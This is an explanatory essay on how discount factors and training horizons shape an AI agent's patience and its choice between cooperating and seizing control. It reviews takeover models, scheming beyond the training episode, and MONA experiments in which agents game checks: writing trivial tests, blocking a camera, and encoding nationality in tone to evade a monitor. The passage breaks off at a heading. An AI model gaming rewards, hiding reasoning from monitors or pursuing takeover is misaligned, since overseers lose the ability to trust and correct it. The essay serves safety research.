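# How training shapes an AI agent's patience, and whether patience favours cooperation or taking control

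## Discount factors, horizons and the choice an AI would face

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Its patience is the weight it gives to later results relative to earlier ones. Economists have long described the patience of people and firms with a single number, and computer scientists use the same number when they train agents. In AI safety, this number matters mainly because it affects a choice that a misaligned agent would face, meaning an agent whose goals conflict with what its developers or users want. The agent could keep working with people and benefit steadily, or it could try to take control by seizing resources or decisions against people's will and with lasting effect. Trying to take control would bring some losses and some risk of failure. The losses come early and the gains come late, so the choice depends partly on the agent's patience.

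Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses a simple model in which an agent earns the same reward in every period for as long as it runs. While people remain in charge, they have a fixed chance each period of shutting it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. The agent can instead take a one-time loss of reward to disable the off-switch, then collect its reward forever with no further risk. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. This strong assumption makes taking control look better than it would to an agent that could fail.

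The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) accounts for the possibility that a takeover fails. It compares the agent's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best plan that involves no takeover. The agent's choice depends on how satisfied it would be with the benign plan, how much it would value the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how likely it thinks success is, and how bad a failed attempt would be. Most of these factors stop mattering for an AI so powerful that it could take over with almost no difficulty. They still matter for a weaker AI, and Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the powerful case. A commenter on the post argues that even an easy takeover may not be worthwhile if the agent could instead get very rich through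 trade and law.

How much an AI gains by cooperating depends partly on what people offer it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) observes that a misaligned AI now has little to lose by rebelling, since people would modify or shut down any system that openly pursued its own goals, and proposes paying AIs for their work. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a deal in which developers donate to a foundation that serves the AI's interests, but most of the money stays in escrow until much later. Redwood expects late payment to suit AIs "without high temporal discount rates".

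### Discount factor, discount rate and effective horizon

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 due next period counts as 9 today. The same payoff two periods away counts as 8.1, because the weight applies again for every period of delay. A payoff *t* periods away therefore has the weight δ^t. (Computer scientists usually write γ for δ.)

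The discount rate expresses the same preference as a percentage, like an interest rate. At a rate of ρ per period, δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a more impatient agent has a higher rate and a lower discount factor. A rate of 10% a year gives a δ of about 0.91 per year. Forethought calculates that, for an AI with this rate, $394 today is worth about the same as a wage of 10 cents a day paid indefinitely.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), is roughly how many periods ahead still matter. It is the sum of the weights on all periods, 1 + δ + δ² and so on, so a payoff of 1 in every period for ever is worth as much as a single immediate payoff of 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 periods, but payoffs beyond it still count. A payoff loses half its weight after about 69 periods, keeps 37% of it at 100 periods and still has 13% at 200.

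| δ | Effective horizon (periods) | Periods until the weight halves | Weight of a payoff 100 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

When the discount factor is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, multiplies the value of an endless stream of equal payoffs by ten.

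An agent is patient when its discount factor δ is close to 1. Patience raises the value of cooperating, because a patient agent loses more by ending a relationship that would have kept benefiting it. It also raises the value of taking control, because a lasting victory would keep benefiting the agent, and a patient agent will accept larger losses now to get it.

In Saklakov's formal model, a higher δ always strengthens the case for confrontation. The economist Thompson's (2025) model in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the opposite result. In it, a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any person, already has people at its mercy and must choose between taking everything they have and taking a moderate share each period. Taking everything yields more at first but less from then on, because people stop producing what they cannot keep. A patient AI therefore takes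 the moderate share, and Thompson warns that attempts to give AIs short-term preferences "may backfire".

Both models discount the future in the same way, but they differ on where the large future gains lie. Saklakov places them after a takeover, while Thompson places them in people's continuing output. The AI's restraint in Thompson's model is slight, since people have already lost control and the AI taxes them and gives nothing in return.

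### The length of a period

The horizon for a given δ, measured in time, depends on how long a period is. With δ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 periods, which is a century if a period is one year and a little over three months if it is one day. For a language model that generates 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second, with each token counted as a period, the horizon is one second.

In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) address the problem in robotics and video games, where an engineer can choose how many times per second an agent acts. They distinguish the number of steps from physical time. An agent with δ = 0.99 that acts 10 times a second looks about 10 seconds ahead. If it acts 50 times a second with the same δ, it looks only about 2 seconds ahead, so it becomes more short-sighted though nobody meant to change its preferences.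 To keep the 10-second horizon, the faster agent needs a δ of about 0.998, the fifth root of 0.99.

Probabilities per period have the same problem. Saklakov's main numerical example combines δ = 0.99 with a 1% risk of shutdown per step. Such an agent has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year if a step is a day, but a 99% chance if a step is a year.

Even a horizon in hours or years has to be compared with how fast the agent can act. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has five minutes to fetch a coffee. If it could not take over the world in five minutes, a takeover would not help it get the coffee. In the discussion of his post, he quotes an earlier report in which he grants that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, and that which spans are "short enough to be safe" depends on what one can do in them.

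### When the relationship may end

An agent may give little weight to next year because it is impatient or because it does not expect to be running then. Both reasons can be expressed as a discount factor. If a relationship has a constant chance *p* of ending in each period, it lasts *t* periods with probability (1 − p)^t. With a discount factor of δ for impatience, a payoff *t* periods away has the weight δ^t × (1 − p)^t = [δ(1 − p)]^t, which is ordinary discounting with a smaller factor. In Saklakov's example, a δ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period combine to about 0.98, which cuts the value of continuing from 100 periods' reward to about 50.

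The equivalence is old. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention it as a philosophical justification for discounting, in which an agent behaves as though it will die with probability 1 − δ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, also interpret δ as the probability of continuing at each step.

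Choices alone may therefore not reveal whether an agent is impatient or expects an early end. An agent with δ = 0.98 that expects to continue behaves almost exactly like an agent with δ = 0.99 that expects a 1% chance of the end each period. People could also shorten an AI's effective horizon without changing its goals, by making it expect an early end. But the equivalence holds only if the ending would cut off every option alike. Replacement risk, the chance that developers shut down, retrain or supersede an AI, doesn't meet this condition because it mostly threatens an AI that cooperates.

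### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Economists call weighting by δ^t exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where *k* sets the steepness, so value drops quickly over the first periods and slowly over distant ones. Fedus and colleagues point to many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way.

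Hyperbolic discounting leads to changes of mind. In the standard example, given by Lattimore and Hutter, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they prefer $100 that day to $110 the next. With *k* = 0.2 per day, the $110 has a present value of $15.28 at the start and the $100 has a present value of $14.29, so a hyperbolic discounter prefers the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 counts in full and the $110 counts as $91.67, so the same discounter prefers the smaller sum. An exponential discounter compares 110 × δ with 100 on both occasions, because the 30-day wait shrinks both sums by the same proportion. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among rules that depend only on the length of the delay, only exponential discounting never produces such reversals.

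An agent that keeps reversing its plans can end up with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that may stop at any step and collect a prize, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as it waits. An agent that counts only the current step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a milder version in simulations, where a hyperbolic agent took a small instant reward at every step while always planning to go for a better, delayed one later. This happened at only one of the steepness settings tested; at the others the hyperbolic agent kept to its plans.

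Hyperbolic discounting can be a reasonable response to uncertainty about risk. Fedus and colleagues, following Peter Sozou, show that an agent that knows the risk of an abrupt end should discount exponentially, while an agent unsure how large that risk is may get exactly the hyperbolic curve. If it survives a year, it has grounds to think the risk was small all along, so one more day of waiting seems to add little risk. An agent that kept revising its estimate this way would have no reason to reverse its choice. By day 365 it would have learned that the risk was probably small, and it would wait for the larger sum as planned. The reversal comes from an agent that applies the steep early part of the curve afresh every day.

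Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that it is a mistake to assume an advanced AI would not have such preferences. In their view, rationality does not guarantee consistency over time, and economists have obscured this by habitually using exponential discounting. If they are right, the choice between cooperation and control becomes harder to predict. An AI that discounts hyperbolically might plan a takeover for next year, then postpone it when the effort and risk became immediate. It might also agree to a long-term bargain in good faith, then break it when a quick gain became available. One of Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover is that the AI behave coherently enough over time to carry out its plan. He compares failing this condition to resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going.

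### Training horizon, time preference and planning ability

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the training process scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Training is divided into episodes. An episode is one run of a task, from its start until the training process settles the reward, for example a game of chess or a programming assignment that ends when the tests run.

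People use an agent's "horizon" in three senses, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. One is the horizon in the training objective, which engineers set through the episode length and the discount factor δ that the algorithm applies to rewards. They may choose δ for reasons unrelated to the agent's character. Fedus and colleagues note that its size also helps keep learning stable, and that researchers have recently treated it as another hyperparameter to tune.

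A trained model's time preference may differ from the discount factor used in training. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) keeps the two separate by distinguishing the incentivised episode, the period over which training directly pressures a model to improve results, from a beyond-episode goal, which concerns anything later. He suggests that developers work out the length of the incentivised episode for every training process, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a given goal extends beyond it.

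A model can be able to plan far ahead without caring about the far future. It may draft a sound five-year plan for a company because a user asked for one, with no preference about how the fifth year turns out. An agent could also care a lot about distant outcomes but be very bad at planning for them. Carlsmith therefore treats the capacity to plan and a long enough "temporal horizon" of concern as separate conditions for a takeover attempt.

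An agent's behaviour often doesn't show why it favours the near term. Lattimore and Hutter group game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead with agents that care about nothing beyond a fixed number of steps. But a chess program of this kind doesn't prefer early wins; it stops searching at a fixed depth. When a language model passes up a larger, later reward, it may give that reward little weight, not expect to receive it, or have failed to work out that waiting would bring more. Offering it a smaller sum now or a larger one later therefore measures its time preference only if the experimenters can rule out the other explanations. Developers also can't infer that preference from the training schedule. Carlsmith worries about a model that is rewarded only within the episode during training but comes out with ambitious goals that extend beyond it.

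## How the training objective sets how far ahead reward counts

A reinforcement learning algorithm makes an action more likely when reward followed it, so it needs a rule for how much of the later reward to credit to each earlier action. Most algorithms use the discounted return, which for an action at step *t* of an episode lasting *T* steps is

G(t) = R(t+1) + δ·R(t+2) + δ²·R(t+3) + … + δ^(T−t−1)·R(T)

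Here R(t+1) is the reward that arrives straight after the action. The sum leaves out rewards from before the action, which the action could not have caused, and rewards after step *T*, because the episode has ended.

### How a late reward changes an early action

Suppose an agent in a maze turns left at its first step and collects a reward of 1 after its hundredth. The agent chooses its turn using a score, where zero means that left and right are equally likely and a higher score favours left. REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms, multiplies the return for the left turn by a learning rate and by a factor for how strongly the score affects the choice (0.5 at even odds), then adds the result to the score. The return here is the reward multiplied by the discount factor δ once for each of the 99 steps of delay. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting (δ = 1), the return is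 1, the score rises from 0 to 0.5, and the chance of turning left next time rises from 50% to 62%. With δ = 0.99, the return is 0.37 and the chance rises only to 55%. With δ = 0.9, the return is 0.00003 and the chance barely changes.

The left turn may have had nothing to do with the reward. Training can account for this only through repetition. Over many episodes, left turns collect more upward pushes than right turns if they lead to reward more often. Tracing a result back to the actions that caused it is called credit assignment. A low δ makes credit assignment almost impossible for distant results, because the pushes are too small to have a noticeable effect.

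The discount factor δ also affects which action training favours. If one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 2 after 100 steps, the delayed reward is worth 0.73 at δ = 0.99 and 1.81 at δ = 0.999. Training therefore favours the immediate reward at δ = 0.99 and the delayed reward at δ = 0.999, though the task is the same.

At δ = 0.99, the 100-step horizon lasts about 17 minutes if each step takes 10 seconds and 100 days if each step takes a day.

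### Discounting as an aid to learning

Engineers usually choose δ for practical reasons, not to express how much they value the future. Some discounting is necessary when a task never ends, since the sum of rewards could otherwise grow without limit. Beyond that, they discount mainly to reduce noise. The return for an early action includes the effects of every later choice and of chance, so a longer horizon adds variation unrelated to the action, and the algorithm needs more episodes to detect the action's effect.

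*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why planning over a short horizon can lead to better decisions even when the goal is good long-term results. It distinguishes the δ that defines success, which is part of the problem, from the δ that a planning algorithm uses, which an engineer can choose. The agent in the paper estimates the effects of its actions from limited observations, then plans as though the estimates were exact.

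When this agent plans with δ = 0, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation, so errors in its estimates of what happens next can't affect its choices. As δ rises, those estimates matter more, and more plans could look best depending on the data it happens to get. A world with 10 situations and two possible actions in each has 1,024 possible plans. Unless every situation offers the same top reward, at least 256 of them can look best once δ is close enough to 1. With little data, the agent will often overfit, choosing a plan that fits accidents in its observations.

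Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with a true δ of 0.99. The agent learned from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best δ for planning could be lower than 0.99, and it rose as the agent received more data. These problems are tiny, and the mathematics does not carry over directly to large neural networks, but the result shows why a low δ in a training run is weak evidence about what the engineers wanted.

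*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an even clearer case, a single training run that applied different discount factors (δ) to different rewards. A low δ worked better for a penalty on repetitive text because it tied the penalty closely to the repeated words, while a higher δ worked better for the correct-answer reward. No single discount factor in that run could therefore represent how much weight the model should give to the future.

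### How OpenAI Five's horizon grew

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it, and in April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the system acts about 7.5 times a second, so each game has roughly 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game.

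*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) measures the horizon in game time, as the length of a step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − δ. Over ten months of training, the team raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840. The table gives the discount factors for four of the horizons they used and the weight each puts on rewards 5 and 45 minutes away.

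| Horizon | δ per step | Weight of a reward 5 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.99778 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 0.19 | practically 0 |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 0.43 | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), the high final δ was meant to favour destroying towers and winning the game over short-term gains such as kills. At the start of a 45-minute game, a win at the end still counted for only about 4% of its full value. The engineers partly made up for this by giving smaller rewards along the way, such as for collecting resources. Berner and colleagues report that these rewards were important for successful training.

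The machines that ran the games sent data to the learning algorithm in pieces of 256 steps, or about 34 seconds, so it never processed 14 minutes of play at once. At the end of each piece, the algorithm used the network's own estimate of future reward in place of the rewards from the rest of the game. As these estimates improved, information about late events passed back from piece to piece until it reached the early decisions.

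To test whether a longer horizon helped, the engineers took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training at several horizons. The agents with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank. This is better evidence than the main run, because the engineers changed many other things in that run while they lengthened the horizon.

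Berner and colleagues also trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds. It beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games before they reached the planned increase to 840 seconds. They concluded that the step from 360 to 840 had not been important. The goal was always to win, and they lengthened the horizon because a stronger agent could use a longer one.

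### Reward at the end of a language model's task

In reinforcement learning for language models, the reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all the software frameworks for this training use a discount factor of δ = 1, and that researchers rarely explore other values.

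In many of these setups, the model receives only one reward, at the end. Without discounting, the return for every token equals that reward, so a correct answer counts the same after 500 tokens as after 50,000, and the first token gets as much credit as the last. This makes credit assignment difficult, because the algorithm reinforces a mistake in a successful response as much as the step that corrected it. It has to compare many responses to tell the two apart.

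When δ = 1, rewards count in full until the episode ends and not at all afterwards. The horizon is therefore the time left in the episode, not the infinite horizon that the formula 1/(1 − δ) gives. Training pushes a model at the start of a long task to care about everything up to the end of the task, and a model one step from the end to care only about that step.

Developers can therefore lengthen a model's training horizon without changing δ, by giving it longer tasks. Published experiments on mathematical reasoning use short ones. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) capped most responses at between 786 and 4,096 tokens, and a model that writes 100 tokens a second would reach the higher cap in about 41 seconds. If developers instead gave an agent a week-long software project and scored only the finished product, the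 same undiscounted objective would credit its first-day decisions with a result six days later.

### How length penalties act as a discount

When training scores only the final answer, the model loses no reward for rambling. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that RLHF has not traditionally used discounting, and that training tends to amplify even a small preference for longer answers, producing much wordier models. Some reasoning models write long responses to questions as simple as "What is 2+3?". Developers can discourage this by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token the model writes.

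Subtracting a small penalty for each token is nearly the same as discounting. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each token reduces the reward by 0.0001. A correct answer then gets 0.95 if it takes 500 tokens and 0.80 if it takes 2,000. Multiplying the reward by δ = 0.9999 for each token instead gives 0.95 and 0.82. The results are similar because δ^K is close to 1 − (1 − δ)K when K, the number of tokens, is well below the effective horizon. A penalty of 0.0001 per token therefore implies an effective horizon of about 10,000 tokens.

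Penalties on time work the same way. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each minute, δ is 0.99 per minute and the horizon is 100 minutes. But while an agent waits for a person to consider a request, a time penalty keeps growing and a token penalty doesn't. An agent trained under a time penalty would therefore have a reason to skip slow steps such as asking for approval.

Whether a discount reduces accuracy depends on how steep it is. Suppose a model can solve a problem with a 500-token method that works 80% of the time or a 2,000-token method that works 90% of the time. With δ = 0.9999, the short method has an expected return of 0.76 and the long one 0.74, so training favours the less reliable method. With δ = 0.99999, the returns are 0.80 and 0.88, so training favours the more reliable one. Ayoub and colleagues prove a general version of this result for tasks with a right-or-wrong reward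 and a finite set of possible strategies. When δ is close enough to 1, the best strategy is the shortest of the most accurate ones. How close δ must be depends on the problem.

They then trained four language models with and without a discount on the reward for correct answers. With the discount, Qwen2.5 7B's average response on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 218 to 170 tokens, with accuracy steady at 91%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 125 to 109 tokens, with accuracy steady at 81%. Results on harder problems varied more. Phi-4 used about a third fewer tokens on a set of olympiad problems, but its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. On a high-school competition set, its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%.

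The equal accuracy is partly due to tuning. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of δ for each model. Among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, they reported the one that gave the shortest responses. In a separate test, lower values shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. They also had to restrain the training, because a model pushed too quickly towards brevity could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

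A penalty per token and a discount treat wrong answers differently. Under discounting, a wrong answer earns nothing however long it is. A penalty makes a long wrong answer worse than a short one, so a model that expects to fail does better by giving up immediately. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that discounting is better because penalties can trap a model in poor strategies that are hard to improve on. It also warns that a model may never learn the value of a correct answer if the reasoning needed to reach it is longer than the effective horizon.

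Discounting can change how a model works through a problem. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports that a model trained with a lower discount factor δ for the correctness reward switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. This apparent impatience concerns persistence within a single response, so it is not evidence that the model would prefer a smaller benefit today to a larger one next year.

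A model might learn several discount factors. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* suggests pairing each with an instruction about how long to take, from as little time as possible to as much as needed. If this worked, the user's instruction would set the model's patience within a task.

### The incentivised episode and the nominal one

How far ahead training pushes a model to look can differ from the length of what developers call an episode. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivised episode, the period over which training directly pressures a model, from the "intuitive" episode, a natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

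The incentivised episode cannot be longer than the whole training process, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends. If training runs from January to July, the limit is six months. The incentivised episode is usually much shorter. When developers score each task separately and reset the environment between tasks, it often matches the nominal episode.

The episode that developers define may not match the period over which training teaches an agent to seek reward if an action in one episode affects reward in the next. Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training makes the agent give to the next day's agent, it is pushing the agent to look beyond the day, even though the developers count each day as an episode.

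Simple policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE, learn to take the 1. Carlsmith reports some remaining confusion about why, since an agent that starts a day with a gift of 10 gets an unusually high reward, which might reinforce the generous habit that led to the gift. In the simplest case, this effect cancels out. The gift arrives before the agent makes today's choice and is equally large whichever way it chooses, so it reinforces both choices by amounts that balance on average. Only the extra 1 for keeping the reward makes a lasting difference.

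Other training methods do extend the incentive. Standard language model training rewards computations at one word that help to predict later words, as well as those that help to predict the next one. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat each predicted word as a separate episode and conclude that the model has no reason to think ahead.

Developers can also train for long-term results using short episodes, by scoring each action on its predicted consequences, as in MONA, which rewards one step at a time. Carlsmith's definition excludes such predictions and counts only consequences that have happened by the time training responds to them.

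The length of the incentivised episode affects whether a model cooperates or tries to take control, even if its goals don't extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith points out that a model seeking only reward within an episode might try to escape or take over to get it, especially if the episode is long. He suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming.

### When selection across episodes rewards patience

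Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an algorithm designed to ignore the future could still produce an agent that plans for it. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
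|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now and reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperating here means giving up reward now to get more later, and has nothing to do with goodwill towards others. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE at δ = 0, so each update counted only the immediate reward. As expected, the agent learned to defect.

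They then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learning algorithm. It trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent's updates still used δ = 0, but with large populations, many agents now learned to cooperate.

The selection step explains the change. An agent that cooperates just before the comparison starts its last step in a better position, so it tends to score higher and be copied. Selection therefore depends on effects that the agent's own updates ignore. Its influence was stronger in larger populations, because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and with more frequent comparisons, because selection had more chances to act.

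Some cooperation appeared even when the algorithm compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current score tends to be high. When they replaced population-based selection with a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

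Q-learning, a different algorithm, sometimes learned to cooperate without any selection. It keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Even at δ = 0, three of five runs settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. In another set of five runs from the same experiments, which Carlsmith reprints, two settled into cooperating. An agent with a steady habit mostly gets the rewards for repeating the same action, which are 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. This pulls the two estimates close together and can keep the agent cooperating.

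These agents are extremely simple, and the one trained with REINFORCE has only one adjustable number. The experiments show that selection can give an agent a longer horizon than the one used in its updates, but not how strongly this would affect a large language model. Carlsmith notes that developers also apply selection when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. He expects this selection pressure to be much weaker than the direct updates, and weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely a model is to scheme.

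Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the agents between copies of the environment after each step, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to another. This returned cooperation to near its original level in most cases, but with 10 agents and a comparison after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not solve the problem in a simulated news service, where a system learned to predict which articles users would click on. Showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. Among systems with the same accuracy, it caused more of this change only above 60% accuracy, which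 suggests that only fairly capable systems could take advantage of the opportunity to influence users.

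## Training that rewards only the next step

A longer training horizon lets a model learn more plans whose early steps are rewarded only later. Some of these plans are reward hacks, which earn a high reward through behaviour the developers would not want if they understood it. A model might weaken a check in one step and exploit the weakness in the next. Myopic training reinforces each action only for its immediate evaluation, so the step that weakens the check gets no credit for the reward earned by exploiting it later.

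Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a version of myopic training meant to produce agents that still act with the future in mind. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, and the agent immediately receives that judgement as reward. What happens later does not change that reward.

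### MONA's objective beside the ordinary one

MONA keeps the immediate reward in the discounted return but replaces all the later ones with a single number, the approval A(t):

Ordinary: G(t) = R(t+1) + δ·R(t+2) + δ²·R(t+3) + …

MONA: G(t) = R(t+1) + A(t)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The rule is therefore ordinary training at δ = 0 with this estimate added to the reward. To apply it, developers cut each finished run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and pass the result to their usual learning algorithm. Rating a chatbot's replies one at a time, as developers often do in RLHF, already works roughly this way.

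In the maze described earlier, where the reward came long after the left turn, an overseer with a map could approve the turn immediately with a score of 1, reinforcing it as strongly as training without discounting does. If the map were wrong, the approval would keep pushing the agent the wrong way, and its later failure to find the reward would not correct the first turn.

Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which variables influence which to prove that ordinary training gives an agent a reason to control every later state and reward in the episode. MONA gives it a reason to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

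### Tests on code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two objectives in three settings, using the same rewards for both and changing only how far back reward flowed. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. This setting represents work in which people rely on an AI to help define success. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how well they covered the problem. Gemini already codes competently, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

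The score for the tests had a tenth the weight of the score for the code. Suppose every test is correct, and the model's code passes 70% of a thorough set but all of a trivial set. Ordinary training gives the thorough tests a reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA gives both sets a reward of 0.1, so it favours neither.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. On the same problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen, and this held across ten runs of each method. MONA's reward ignored test coverage, so it did not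 teach thoroughness, but it left the model's existing habit of writing varied tests largely intact.

The second setting tested whether a model would hide its reasoning from a monitor. Gemini summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The data were rigged so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

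Ordinary training pushed the score above that limit, although the monitor almost never found a mention of nationality. The model had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the rigged data, in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities and left everything else the same, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its performance. In one run the experimenters accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect that earlier safety training, rather than the monitor, caused the hiding by making Gemini reluctant to mention nationality.

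The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it earns most by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The grid is simple enough that the experimenters could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. MONA also trained the blocking out of an agent that had started out always doing it, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

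Heath's (2026) follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The first two rows below come from data that the original team released, and the third comes from Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
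| MONA, learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The hack did not return with the learned overseer, but the agent mostly failed the task. It could barely push a box, so it was unlikely to get around the camera. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. The experiment does not settle whether MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

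### The overseer's foresight as a ceiling

MONA makes the overseer, rather than the learning algorithm, responsible for looking ahead, so the overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible strategy. They also prove that if the approvals come from an expert accurately forecasting their own results, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can pick a better action than the expert would at each step, but it judges that action by how the expert would carry on afterwards.

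MONA loses the most performance when the best plan surprises everyone. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would not have learned it. Go has an exact rule for who won, so a surprising strategy that wins must be good, but when a reward only approximates what people want, a surprising strategy that scores well may be exploiting flaws in the reward.

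Approval can work even when it is only a rough forecast. In the grid, adding noise to the approval made the agent fail more often when it optimised only one step ahead, but a somewhat longer horizon restored its performance without bringing back the hack. Very noisy approval was worse at preventing hacking than no approval.

It matters more that the overseer does not learn from results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried a form of approval that seemed reasonable. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training could not change, let it decide on the loan, and used the outcome as the approval. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the rewarded answer. An overseer who consulted a prediction market could have the same problem if traders noticed the hidden signal and bet on the agent's success. At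 the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and scores every action by it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

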